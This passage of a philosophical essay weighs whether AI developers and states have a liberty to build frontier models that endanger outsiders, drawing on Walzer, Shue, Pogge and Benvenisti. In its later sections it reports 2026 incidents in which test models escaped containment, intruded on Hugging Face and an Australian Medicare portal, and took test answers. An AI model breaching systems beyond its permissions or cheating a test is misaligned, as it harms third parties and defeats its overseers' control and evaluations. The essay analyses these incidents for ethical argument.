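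The second judgment is for foreigners deciding whether to intervene, who should require only a much looser fit. A military or religious regime may have deep roots in a country's history even though nobody ever voted for it, which is why undemocratic rulers have repeatedly rallied their people against invaders. Unless the lack of fit is "radically apparent", foreigners should hold back and act as if the regime were legitimate, even if they believe it isn't. They may say so, but only the country's citizens may act on that belief.

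So citizens' right of revolution doesn't pass to foreigners who share their aims, and an invitation from rebels doesn't usually change that. Walzer concedes that rebels with the visible support of a clear majority could in principle invite a foreign army, but he thinks rebels with that much support no longer need one.

Walzer's earlier book, *Just and Unjust Wars*, was a little harder on tyrants. In a footnote, he writes that a government set up against its people's will and ruling by violence may well forfeit its right to defend itself, even against a foreign invasion. This is closer to what his critics wanted than his 1980 essay, which protects such a government from invasion unless its conduct is extreme or its people don't resist.

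### The rules of disregard

Walzer begins with the domestic analogy, which treats states as if they were individual persons in a society. In its strictest form, the analogy implies that only aggression justifies war, so no state may attack another because of how the other treats its own citizens. He thinks this rule is too rigid, and his rules of disregard set out when foreigners may cross a border anyway.

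Walzer allows foreign states to intervene to help a secession or a war of national liberation. Some states contain more than one political community, and if one of these is in active revolt, there is no fit between it and the government it is fighting. But Walzer asks for proof that the community exists. A movement has to rally its own people and make some headway by itself before foreigners can help it, and an appeal to the principle of self-determination isn't enough. He thinks that Katanga, the mineral-rich province that tried to leave the Congo in the early 1960s, had no genuine national movement.

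Foreigners may also intervene in a civil war to counter another foreign power that has already joined in. Mill's example was Hungary, which rose against Austrian rule in 1848 and was doing well until the Austrian emperor asked the Tsar for help and a Russian army invaded. Mill thought Britain should then have fought on the Hungarian side. Walzer thinks the right to counter-intervene doesn't depend on which side has the better cause. Some of his critics disliked this neutrality, but Walzer answers that without it there would be no rules of war, and anyone who thought they were good would be permitted to do whatever they thought necessary. He adds that a state may have the right to intervene even when its political principles mean it ought to stay out.

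Finally, foreigners may act when a government massacres or enslaves people under its rule. They should assume that such a government doesn't fit the community, or that there is no community left for it to fit. In 1980 Walzer added the expulsion of very large numbers of people. He thought that either the tens of thousands of people murdered or the millions of refugees could have justified India's 1971 invasion of East Pakistan, which led to the creation of Bangladesh. He chose these extreme cases to exclude what he calls "ordinary" oppression. By democratic standards most states in history have been oppressive, so a rule that allowed foreigners to invade all of them would allow war almost everywhere. Because states often claim noble motives for selfish invasions, he puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who invokes an exception.

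These exceptions all concern what happens inside a state's borders, so none covers a state that treats its own people well but harms people elsewhere. Walzer deals with such harm under aggression, which he defines narrowly. He considers aggression the only crime that one state can commit against another, and everything else is "as it were, a misdemeanor". If a government let a developer release a model that criminals then used against foreign hospitals, it would not be an aggressor in this sense, because it would have sent no army anywhere. It might still have wronged the patients. Walzer says little about wrongs of this size in his theory of war, but that doesn't mean he permits them.

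### Rights as a division of authority

Walzer's most useful idea for the present question is probably his claim, in the 1980 essay, that rights distribute decision-making authority. An individual's right marks out an area of personal choice in which officials, even kind ones, may not choose for that person. A woman's right to choose whom she marries, for example, makes the decision hers whether or not she decides well. A community's right does the same for an area of political choice.

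In Hohfeld's terms, this gives a people mainly an immunity and a claim against interference, not a liberty to do whatever they decide. The critic Gerald Doppelt wrote that on Walzer's view a sovereign state may violate its citizens' rights. Walzer replied that he gives no such permission. He opposes the violations and denies only that philosophers' opposition to them is enough to justify an invasion.

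The idea also raises the question of how large the area of political choice is, which Walzer didn't need to answer. The choices he defends concern a country's constitution, religion, politics and rulers. It seems right that these belong to the people who will live with the results. He offers no argument that a people also has sole authority over choices whose results fall largely on others. The comparison with individuals suggests that it doesn't, since the woman's right to choose her husband doesn't include a right to choose her neighbour's.

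Walzer is inclined to think that individual rights come from ideas about personality and moral agency, and so don't depend on any government. But they become enforceable only in a political community that has collectively recognised them, and he thinks the globe isn't such a community, or isn't one yet. The only global community is one of nations, and the rights recognised in it have been "minimal and largely negative". They protect the integrity of nations and regulate their commercial and military dealings.

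This short list leaves out positive duties, such as sharing the profits of frontier models with poor countries, but it doesn't obviously leave out the duty not to harm them. An agreement about the sale of dangerous models would be a fairly ordinary commercial regulation. So one could accept Walzer's sceptical view of global rights and still think states can owe each other duties about AI.

### The four critics

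Charles Beitz, Gerald Doppelt, David Luban and Richard Wasserstrom published criticisms of Walzer's book between 1978 and 1980. All four complained that he claimed to start from individual rights but ended up protecting states, including states that oppress their citizens.

Wasserstrom asked how an attack aimed narrowly at a tyrannical government could take anything from people whose rights that government had already taken away. Walzer answers that they still have the right of revolution, which includes the right to decide when and whether to use it, and that invaders replace their loyalties and calculations of risk with someone else's. Wasserstrom also found it "surprisingly unrealistic" to suppose that a modern state can't control its citizens without their genuine consent. Walzer points to the Sandinistas in Nicaragua, who believed that the Somoza government couldn't survive active opposition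 and were proved right in 1979. But one successful revolution doesn't show much about states with better police. If an informer in every block of flats makes rebellion hopeless, it is a stretch to call people's failure to rebel a decision that foreigners should respect. Walzer accepts part of the objection, agreeing that in international society even a government that merely keeps control of its people has the rights of sovereignty.

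Doppelt argues that a struggle decided by force at home is no more an act of self-determination than one decided with the help of foreign troops. Walzer replies that force at home always depends on some social support, because soldiers and policemen come from families, villages and classes, and won't fight for long, or with discipline, for a regime that has none. A foreign army's strength depends instead on the politics of another country. This is a good but incomplete answer, because the support may come from a small part of society that benefits from the regime.

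Doppelt and Wasserstrom also cited South Africa to try to show that ordinary oppression could justify intervention. Walzer thinks that apartheid already fits his exceptions. Black activists described their people as virtual slaves and their struggle as one of national liberation, and the government made the second claim more plausible by insisting that black South Africans were a separate nation. Walzer's willingness to count virtual slavery as slavery makes his theory more humane but its exceptions less definite. He admits that people commonly describe ordinary oppression as enslavement, as Marxists do when they speak of wage slavery.

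David Luban argued that states owe non-intervention only to legitimate states, and that there can be clear evidence that a government lacks its people's consent. As Walzer quotes him, Luban would allow a proportionate war in defence of "socially basic human rights", meaning security and subsistence. Walzer's main reply is that this licence to intervene would in practice go to the officials of foreign states, and he sees no reason to give them that authority. He adds that a war to establish rights that people don't yet enjoy is an attempt to maximise the enjoyment of rights, much as a utilitarian would maximise well-being. He concedes that he and Luban agree about governments that murder or starve their own people.

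Luban thought that foreigners should have rescued Nicaragua's Sandinistas after they lost their first campaign in September 1978, while Walzer is glad that nobody did. Before fighting again in the summer of 1979, the rebels negotiated a broader alliance, and their new partners made them commit to the kind of government they would set up. A rescue would have cut the bargaining short and let the rescuers choose the winners. That is a real loss, and foreign governments that sponsor revolutions often ignore it. But without a rescue, Nicaraguans had to live under Somoza for months longer and then go through a second war. Walzer doesn't explain how to weigh this against the value of a revolution they had made themselves.

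In his rejoinder, *The Romance of the Nation State*, Luban attacked the idea of a common life directly, calling the unified nation-state a myth that glosses over class conflict, violence and repression. This seems to be the most damaging objection, because Walzer's whole account depends on there being some common life to protect. Walzer describes the common life as a product of struggle, often brutal, and doesn't claim that it is harmonious. But if the army and the landlords have done the most to shape that life, the peasants may wonder how much of what outsiders are respecting is theirs.

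Beitz wrote that in a world of growing interdependence, it was an "evident falsity" that politics in each country develops within relatively closed borders. Walzer answered that no country has ever been perfectly closed, but that countries are obviously relatively closed. Colonial peoples wouldn't have cared so much about independence if it made no difference who governed them, and Cuba, Yugoslavia and Iran had all changed course because of what happened at home. These examples show that local politics matters a great deal, which is enough for his case against invasion, but not that foreigners' decisions matter little. For example, when the Commerce Department issued its order to Anthropic, people around the world lost access to two models on the same day.

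Nearly thirty years later Beitz returned to the debate in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited* (2009). He conceded Walzer's point that none of the critics had thought enough about what self-determination means and why anyone should care about it. Beitz now accepted that a political culture can matter morally even when its values are objectionable, because people identify with it and have built their plans around it. But he attributed this importance to the welfare of individuals, and he thought Walzer gave political culture too much weight. Beitz justifies humanitarian intervention by appeal to human rights, standards that go beyond any local political morality, whereas Walzer justifies it by saying that self-determination has broken down.

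Beitz also distinguishes Walzer's view from an older tradition with which he had once grouped it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Christian Wolff thought that states had rights against intervention however harshly their rulers treated their subjects. Walzer gives states rights for the sake of the communities within them rather than for their own sake, so a state's rights can lapse when its rulers attack those communities.

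Beitz also shows that "fit" is ambiguous. Walzer first uses it for what foreigners should presume, then for the standard that makes a government legitimate, and then for something a government can have even when it is "objectively illegitimate". The meaning affects how easily foreigners could rebut the presumption. If fit means that a government represents its people, then rigged elections and full prisons count heavily against it, and Luban is close to winning the argument. If it means only that a government has grown out of local history, those facts count for much less, but then it isn't clear why the government's victims should want foreigners to respect it. Walzer seems to need the weaker meaning to defend non-intervention, but much of the word's appeal comes from the stronger one.

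### What depends on the case being war

Some of Walzer's reasons apply only to military force. He bases the ban on invasion on the expectation that citizens will resist, and he thinks the aggressor's particular wrong is to make people risk their lives to keep their rights. A diplomatic protest doesn't do this, and neither does a treaty that a state is free to refuse. In a note to the 1980 essay, Walzer says he was concerned only with military intervention and doesn't mean to rule out all diplomatic or economic pressure. His 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars* calls for a separate and more permissive theory of force short of war. Beitz may have been closer to Walzer than the argument suggests, because his own 1979 book set military intervention aside and discussed milder kinds of interference.

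Other parts of Walzer's theory don't depend on violence. In the same note, he says that his arguments rule out outsiders determining a country's constitutional arrangements, whatever means they use. The value of a common life, and the idea that rights distribute authority, would count against a bloodless takeover too.

Suppose that an American developer plans to publish the weights of a model that could help people make nerve gas, and that Brazil asks the United States to prevent it. The Brazilian government can make this request without deciding whether the American government represents its people. Walzer's argument from ignorance hardly weakens the complaint, because Brazilian officials may know a good deal about nerve gas even if they know very little about American politics. Under the presumption of fit, they should treat the American decision as the decision of a people. That gives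 them a reason to be civil about how Americans govern themselves, but it also means they can hold the American people responsible for the decision.

It would be different if Brazil demanded a permanent veto over everything that American developers train. Americans would lose the authority to decide many things that mainly affect themselves, such as which models their schools and courts can use. Walzer's reasons for leaving such choices to the people who live with them would apply almost in full, even though the veto would require no soldiers and might make the world safer.

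## The case that duties to others limit both firms and states

Brazil's complaint about the nerve-gas model depends on the thought that Americans, like everyone else, may not do certain things to Brazilians. People who want duties to limit both firms and states start from the same thought, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a duty not to harm others without justification.
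2. A liberty covers only acts that breach no duty.
3. Some ways of developing frontier models harm or endanger outsiders without justification.
4. Being a firm or a state doesn't cancel the duty.
5. So neither a firm nor a state has a liberty to develop frontier models in those ways.

The third premise covers only "some ways" of developing models because a claim about all of them would be much harder to defend. For example, a developer that trains a small model on a well-guarded machine and then deletes it probably harms nobody. The conclusion is therefore also limited to some ways of developing models, and it leaves open who, if anyone, may stop a developer that uses them anyway.

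Few people reject the first premise outright, though Thomas Hobbes came close where states are concerned. He thought that nothing is unjust where no common power enforces agreements, and that sovereigns have no such power over them. On this view, a state owes foreigners nothing until they share an enforcer. Hobbes's view is hard to follow consistently, since it would also leave a state with no grounds for complaint when foreigners poison its rivers.

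The words "without justification" matter because some harms breach no duty. A bakery can take customers from the one across the street through fair competition, and a surgeon can cut open a patient who has agreed to it. A critic therefore gains little by denying the first premise, and will do better to argue that developers have a justification.

The second premise is true by Hohfeld's definition of a liberty, so no evidence could refute it. Conflicts between duties don't refute it either, because the first premise forbids only unjustified harm. A government might owe its own citizens a model that will help defend them, and also seem to owe foreigners a duty not to endanger them by building it. If its reason for building the model is good enough, it had no duty to hold back, so this also becomes a dispute about justification.

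To refute the fourth premise, a critic would have to explain how people can escape a duty by forming an organisation. If three friends may not empty a drum of solvent into a river, registering a company doesn't make it permissible. States are a harder case, because most people accept that a state may tax and imprison, which individuals may not. But a state mostly holds those powers over people who live under its laws. A defender of state sovereignty would need to show that a state's special standing also permits it to harm strangers, and Walzer's account of the common life doesn't show that.

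Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. It would fail if development neither harmed nor endangered outsiders, if the people affected had consented, or if the benefits were large enough to justify the harm. It would also fail if someone else, such as a criminal customer, bore all the responsibility. Where no harm has occurred yet, the premise depends on whether exposing people to a risk of harm can itself breach the duty.

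### Shue on ends and means

Most writing on the limits of sovereignty, including Walzer's, is about what governments do to their own people, but the philosopher Henry Shue considered what they do to everyone else. In *Eroding Sovereignty* (1997), he argued that there are external limits on how a state may pursue its own economic ends. A country may decide to become richer without asking foreigners, but if it does so by burning so much coal that other people's land floods, the effects on those people limit what it may do. Part of Shue's reason is that states claim sovereignty as a right, and a right, unlike mere power, exists only under norms that also set its limits.

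Shue had earlier written about companies that move dangerous processes to countries with weaker rules, which he called exporting hazards. *The evolving spheres of international justice* mentions Bhopal and Chernobyl as events that made this idea more important. An American company's subsidiary ran the pesticide plant at Bhopal, where a gas leak killed thousands of Indians in 1984. A state ran the reactor at Chernobyl, whose fallout crossed much of Europe in 1986. It would be odd if a Swedish reindeer herder's complaint about his contaminated animals depended on whether a company or a government had owned the reactor.

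Under Shue's distinction, Americans are free to want the best frontier models in the world, but not to get them by any method they like. The distinction is less helpful when a people can't reach an end without the harmful means. Shue faced this problem in his work on climate, where he separated the emissions poor people need to survive from luxury emissions and thought it unfair to treat the two alike. A government could similarly argue that its people's lives depend on frontier models, perhaps because the models will help discover medicines. That may turn out to be true of some models, but the government would still have to show that the medicines depended on the particular step that endangered outsiders.

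### Pogge on harm across borders

Thomas Pogge built a much more ambitious argument on the duty not to harm foreigners in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002). He grants, for the sake of argument, the common view in rich countries that people there have only weak duties to help distant strangers. But he argues that rich countries, together with the elites of poor countries, harm the poor by imposing rules on the world economy that foreseeably keep people in poverty when other rules wouldn't. For instance, these rules let whoever seizes power in a country sell its oil and borrow in its name, which rewards coups and pays for dictatorships.

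Pogge's view of partiality is the part of his work that carries over most easily. He accepts that people may favour their families and compatriots when deciding whom to help, but not when deciding whom to harm. A mother may pay for her own son's schooling and not for the neighbour's, but she has to drive just as carefully past the neighbour's son. If Pogge is right, American officials can't discount a harm to Australians on the grounds that the victims aren't American. This is probably the best support for the fourth premise as it applies to states, whose usual excuse is that they work for their own people.

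Pogge's critics mostly object to how broadly he defines harm. Satz (2005), in *What do we owe the global poor?*, criticises his use of causal contribution to settle who owes what, and his attempt to derive everything that people owe the global poor from the duty not to harm them. The argument about frontier models can avoid both problems because it is compatible with other duties and doesn't depend on counting a whole economic order as an injury. The
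 causal chain is short when, for example, a developer's model breaks into somebody's computers.

A different objection does carry over. Steinhoff (2012), in *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor*, argues that even if Pogge were right about what states do, he couldn't simply pass the responsibility on to individuals. Likewise, if a developer wrongs an outsider, it doesn't follow that every engineer, shareholder and subscriber does. Pogge himself, in *Severe Poverty as a Violation of Negative Duties* (2005), holds the present citizens of rich countries responsible only for the recent design of the global order. By the same reasoning, an engineer who joined a firm last month would not be responsible for last year's release, but could be for the next one.

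Whether a harm breaches a negative duty also affects what should happen afterwards. Cruft (2005), in *Human Rights and Positive Duties*, points out that Pogge's account makes remedying poverty as urgent as a killer's obligation to take steps to stop killing. A developer that has damaged a stranger's systems owes the repair, which puts it in a different position from a security company that happens to be able to help.

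### Benvenisti on trusteeship

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), Eyal Benvenisti, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, argues from the nature of public power that sovereignty should include a trusteeship towards humanity at large. A trustee is someone who holds power for the benefit of others. People used to think of sovereignty as something like owning a large estate, separated from its neighbours by rivers or deserts. Benvenisti thinks it is now more like owning a small flat in a crowded tower block.

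He asks fairly little of governments. When their national policies have effects abroad, they should take foreigners' interests into account. In an earlier version of the argument, summarised by International Law Reporter (2011), they should do this even where no treaty requires it. They should also give foreigners a hearing. They may still favour their own citizens, and they have to give way mainly where they would lose nothing by it.

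McCrudden (2013), in *AJIL Symposium*, restates the question as how far states must consider the effects of their internal decisions on outsiders. The US Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic, which cut foreign customers off from a service they relied on, is a good test case. The United States probably didn't breach a duty not to harm them, since states don't generally owe foreigners continued access to a product. On the five-step argument, the customers may therefore have no complaint. On Benvenisti's view, they do have a complaint if officials never considered how the order would affect them, even if the order was sensible.

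Benvenisti's duty is therefore broader than the duty not to harm, because it covers any serious effect on outsiders, but in another way it requires less. Suppose officials in Washington listened to the Brazilians, considered their fear of nerve gas, and then let the developer publish the weights anyway. The officials could fairly say that they had taken Brazil into account. But if publication would harm Brazilians without justification, the first premise rules it out, however carefully the officials listened.

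His theory is also about governments. A company's directors hold power on behalf of the company and its shareholders, not as trustees for humanity, so the theory affects developers mainly through the states that regulate them. The duty not to harm, by contrast, applies to developers directly.

Colonial powers also claimed to act for humanity. A defence of the theory in Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013) concedes this, but answers that trusteeship means inviting foreigners to be heard in a state's decisions and gives no state a licence to intervene in another. Walzer could accept most of that, since he objected to outsiders taking the decision away from a people. The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. In an essay summarised by International Law Reporter (2026), Benvenisti reads the opinion as support for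 his view that sovereigns have more than domestic responsibilities. The support is rather weak, because the phrase comes from a passage on fairness between generations and the opinion isn't binding.

### Hugging Face

Some of the clearest evidence for the third premise comes from developers' internal tests, with no customer involved. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards to do so. The models got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and took the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) later found that they had also entered four accounts on four other online services during the same incident, and a few more accounts during other tests.

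OpenAI accepted that the models were its own and called the incident unprecedented. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that in its August technical report, the company blamed a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its makers intend) as much as a failure of security, and traced the behaviour back to more than two months before the breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. These earlier signs make it harder to excuse the breach as bad luck.

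Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and had begun containing the damage before OpenAI's staff made contact. OpenAI then joined the investigation and contributed to Hugging Face's report. It said it would notify the owners of the other services directly, and it withdrew the unreleased model from research use. It also gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work, which is a slightly odd form of amends because it gains OpenAI a user, though Hugging Face may well have wanted it. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention compensation. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. Hugging Face can choose not to press a claim, but it had not agreed to the intrusion beforehand.

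### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, about a month before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching public spending on medicine during an internal test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names that weren't public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

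Ministers said at the time that the agent's dealings with three other Australian websites seemed entirely normal. Documents the government tabled in parliament in November slightly complicate that account. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

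OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach angered the Australian government at least as much as the breach itself. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't write to the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, and then used an inbox meant for tips from the public. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company told reporters that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". The government added to the delay. Its staff first saw the email on 11 September, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it until 19 September.

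On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opened his evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney with an apology. He said the company "should have handled our responsibilities better", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He promised OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately, even if it had only partial information, and said it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that OpenAI had begun monitoring training in real time and had told the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another hack.

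So Australia received an apology, technical information about the breach, and promises about future conduct, but no prosecution followed. The federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government has instead accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and plans to legislate in 2027. One suggests a new offence for a company whose model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. This would make part of the moral duty law, but only for harm within the jurisdiction of Australian courts.

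The agency had to take the portal offline, and its staff spent days working out what had happened, so the incident did at least some harm, although Albanese called the direct implications minor. It was also an intrusion. If a stranger picks the lock of an office, reads the files and leaves everything in place, the owner has a complaint even if she never loses a cent. Defenders of the third premise can either rely on the small harms or widen the first premise to include a duty not to intrude on what belongs to others. Widening it seems better, because the agency would have had much the same complaint if the intrusion had caused no disruption.

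### Anthropic, Google and a case after release

Other developers' models have also entered outside organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. The company later searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites, and its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney inquiry that it had found none. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, from the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, mentions that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. This is weak evidence, since the report doesn't name the companies. What Anthropic and Google have done for the affected organisations is also less clear than what OpenAI has done in its two cases.

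The most serious case of the year involved a released product, and it fits the argument badly. On 10 February, an eighteen-year-old allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town's residents that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police to the suspect, Fortune (2026) reports. In a letter to the Canadian minister Evan Solomon, OpenAI promised to improve its detection systems and periodically reassess their thresholds for possible violence.

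A failure to warn, if it breaches any duty, normally breaches a positive one. OpenAI may well have had such a duty, and its apology suggests that it thought so. But the killings support the third premise only if OpenAI's product contributed to them, and OpenAI didn't say in its apology that it had. Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death came closer to supporting the premise, since she blamed the chatbot itself, but the case never reached trial.

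### How far the incidents support the premise

Several objections to the third premise don't apply to the intrusions. Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government had agreed to take part in a test. No criminal customer was involved, so the developer can't shift responsibility to one. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", and there's no reason to doubt this, but people can breach a duty of care without intending harm.

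A justification is harder to rule out. OpenAI was testing its models for dangerous abilities partly to guard against them, and outsiders benefit when a developer does this well. If such tests sometimes failed no matter how careful the developer was, the benefit might still justify running them. But the warning signs suggest that OpenAI could have been more careful. The Medicare agent was only looking up health spending, which makes that breach even harder to defend. OpenAI didn't publicly try to justify either incident, and its apology to Australia would make little sense if it thought it had done nothing wrong.

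None of this is direct evidence that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe. The damage in the two best-documented intrusions was limited, no one died, and Hugging Face's own staff stopped the models there. The models seem to have been looking for answers to the questions they had been given. An argument from these incidents to mass deaths would need further evidence about what future models will be able to do, what they will aim at, and how well other people's defences will hold. The incidents do show that a developer can lose control of its own models during a test and take weeks to notice. The limited damage isn't very reassuring, because it may be due more to what the models happened to be looking for than to any safeguard. So the third premise is well supported for intrusions of this kind, but for catastrophes it still depends on the claim about endangering people, and therefore on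 the ethics of risk.

These cases show only that OpenAI may not train or test models without adequate containment and monitoring. The company seems to accept this, since it said in July that it was tightening its controls even though this would slow its research. A developer that could contain its models reliably would regain nearly all of its liberty to test them, but one that had no way to do so would have to stop running tests like the ones in these cases, even if its government had licensed them.

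Outsiders also need to find out when a developer has breached a duty to them. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI publicly discussed what it called the "wiki incident" only after Reuters had reported it, and that the company then said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies still decide whether to disclose a breach, although both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring it. Australia's own systems had failed to detect the agent in June, and the government might still not know about it if OpenAI had not reviewed its records and sent the email.

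## Whether a firm can claim the rights of a political community

In October a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer about the company's tests. It would hardly have tried this with an American cabinet secretary, who could have replied that the United States doesn't answer to foreign parliaments. Nobody seems to have thought OpenAI could give the same reply. Yet developers use the language of states. Anthropic calls its description of how Claude should behave a constitution, and OpenAI's 2018 charter declares a fiduciary duty to humanity. If a firm had the standing that Walzer gives to states, outsiders would have to presume that its decisions were those of a community, and leave its members to correct most of its faults.

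Walzer also wrote about business corporations, and he was much less deferential to them.

### The car workers of Flint

In "Civil Disobedience and Corporate Authority", a 1969 essay reprinted in *Obligations* (1970), Walzer defended the car workers who occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, in the winter of 1936–37. They stopped work and stayed inside so that the company couldn't replace them. A 1935 federal law had given workers the right to form unions, but many companies ignored it.

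Walzer argued that a corporation governs people without their political consent. It makes rules and punishes those who break them, backed by the state's police and courts. As *From Labor Sit-Downs to Civil Rights Sit-Ins* (2024) explains, liberal theories of civil disobedience assumed that protesters faced a roughly democratic government, while General Motors' workers faced an autocracy inside a democracy. They could therefore defy the company without challenging the state. Walzer still expected them to show that their conditions were oppressive, try formal channels first, use as little coercion as possible and be willing to negotiate, and he thought they had done so. In 1939, however, the Supreme Court called a sit-down at the Fansteel company an illegal seizure of property and let the employer refuse to take the strikers back, although the company had also broken labour law.

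The essay doesn't settle whether outsiders must respect a firm. The car workers were insiders, so their strike was more like a revolution than a foreign intervention, and Walzer thinks citizens may overthrow governments that foreigners have to leave alone. A firm could admit that it rules its staff autocratically and still claim protection from outsiders, as an undemocratic state can. Anyone who rejects that claim has to show that firms lack whatever protects even a bad state.

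### Pullman, Illinois

George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, built a town for his workers south of Chicago in the early 1880s. He owned the houses, shops, theatre, library and church, and only rented them out. *Pullman*, the economist Richard Ely's magazine study of the new town, described it as the most extensive experiment of its kind. Ely admired the buildings but called the regime "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism". In 1894, after Pullman cut wages without cutting rents, his workers went on strike. *Rethinking Pullman* recounts that the strike shut down rail traffic across much of the country and brought federal troops into Chicago before it collapsed. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the parts of the town it didn't need for manufacturing.

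Walzer, in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), agrees that owning a town gives nobody the right to rule it. His reason comes from the book's general theory, which Reiner (2025) summarises in *Walzer and Justice*. Goods have different meanings, and people should get each one for reasons connected with its meaning, as when medical care goes to the sick. Nobody should get one good merely because they already have another. Pullman's money could properly buy land and machinery, but political power is a different good, and people should get it from those they will govern.

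Walzer then asks why the factory should be any different from the town. Pullman had founded and risked his money on both, and people had come to both by choice. Walzer finds no good answer, and concludes that workers should have a share in governing large companies. *Michael Walzer, Industrial Democracy, and Complex Equality* (Mayer, 2001) calls the distribution of power at work the most pervasive injustice that Walzer identifies in the book. Walzer had made a similar case in *Town Meetings & Workers’ Control*, an essay for the magazine *Dissent* that presented the best argument for socialism as an extension of the argument for democracy.

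By this reasoning, owning a model's weights gives a developer no authority over other people. The comparison with Pullman isn't exact, because a chatbot's users don't live on the company's property and can usually switch to another chatbot. But the people Pullman ruled had signed a lease, while many of those whom a frontier model could harm have no dealings with its developer.

Another passage in *Spheres of Justice* bears on the claim that developers should decide because they know their models best. Walzer is responding to Plato, who compared the state to a ship that needs a trained pilot. He argues that passengers put themselves in the pilot's hands only after they have decided where to go, and that political power is largely about choosing destinations and the risks worth running to reach them. A developer's knowledge may qualify it to work out how to reach a goal, but not to decide for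 everyone what chance of disaster is worth taking for new medicines. Walzer can't mean that every risk to strangers needs a vote, since even driving to work puts strangers at risk. But a decision that exposes whole countries to danger looks much more like the choices he reserves for politics.

### A developer against Walzer's conditions

Walzer's defence of states relies on a common life, membership, self-determination, and a place where people can enforce their rights. An AI developer does poorly on all four, though to different degrees.

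OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Their staff may work long hours together and believe strongly in what they are doing, but they live in other communities, and many will stay only a few years. Walzer's contract between the living, the dead and those not yet born fits a country like Japan better than it fits a company whose owners could sell it within a year.

Walzer also treats people's readiness to defend their state as evidence that it deserves respect. OpenAI's staff showed a kind of loyalty in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him. They evidently cared about their leader, their colleagues and their work, and perhaps their shares. But unlike most citizens who resist an invasion, they were prepared to abandon the institution itself and carry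 on together in another.

Walzer describes a political community as a group whose members distribute power to one another and avoid sharing it with anyone else if they can. It is hard to say who the corresponding members of a firm are, because shareholders can vote but needn't live under the company's rules, while employees live under the rules but get no vote from their jobs. A firm can also dismiss a tenth of its workforce quickly, but if a government drove out a tenth of its citizens, Walzer would consider that one of the few grounds for a foreign invasion.

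Self-determination is a more promising argument for the firm, at least in principle. Directors run most companies and shareholders can replace them, so the staff decide rather little. But a developer whose staff owned it and elected its managers would have a fair claim to set its own pay, hours and hiring without interference. Releasing a model, however, would also affect people outside the firm, and the staff's vote would give them no more authority over outsiders than citizens' votes give a state.

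Developers depend on a political community to enforce rights and don't supply one themselves. Anthropic took its dispute with the Pentagon to American courts, and an engineer whose employer withheld her pay would go to them too. If thieves copied a model's weights, the developer would call the police. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) studies how AI companies gain authority over what people expect of the future. It attributes states' authority over those expectations to democratic legitimacy, territory and coercive power, and finds that none of these applies to OpenAI or Anthropic.

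The ignorance of outsiders, one of Walzer's reasons for restraint, gives a frontier developer little support. Most people know even less about such a firm than Americans knew about Nicaragua, but largely because developers keep secrets. Walzer's foreigners are ignorant because a country's history is long and its loyalties are hard to read from abroad. OpenAI, for example, refused to disclose the size of GPT-4, the hardware it used or how it had built the training data (Singh and Reuel, 2025, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*). Firms may have good commercial and security reasons for such secrecy, but they can't fairly withhold the evidence and then tell people that they know too little to object.

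### Whether a firm is a government

Some economists would say that comparing firms with states is a mistake because firms don't govern anyone. In 1972 Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that telling an employee to type a letter is like telling a grocer to sell you tuna, since either side can end the relationship. On this view a firm is a bundle of contracts, so it would have no claim to a political community's rights. Its managers could claim only the rights of the people who had signed the contracts.

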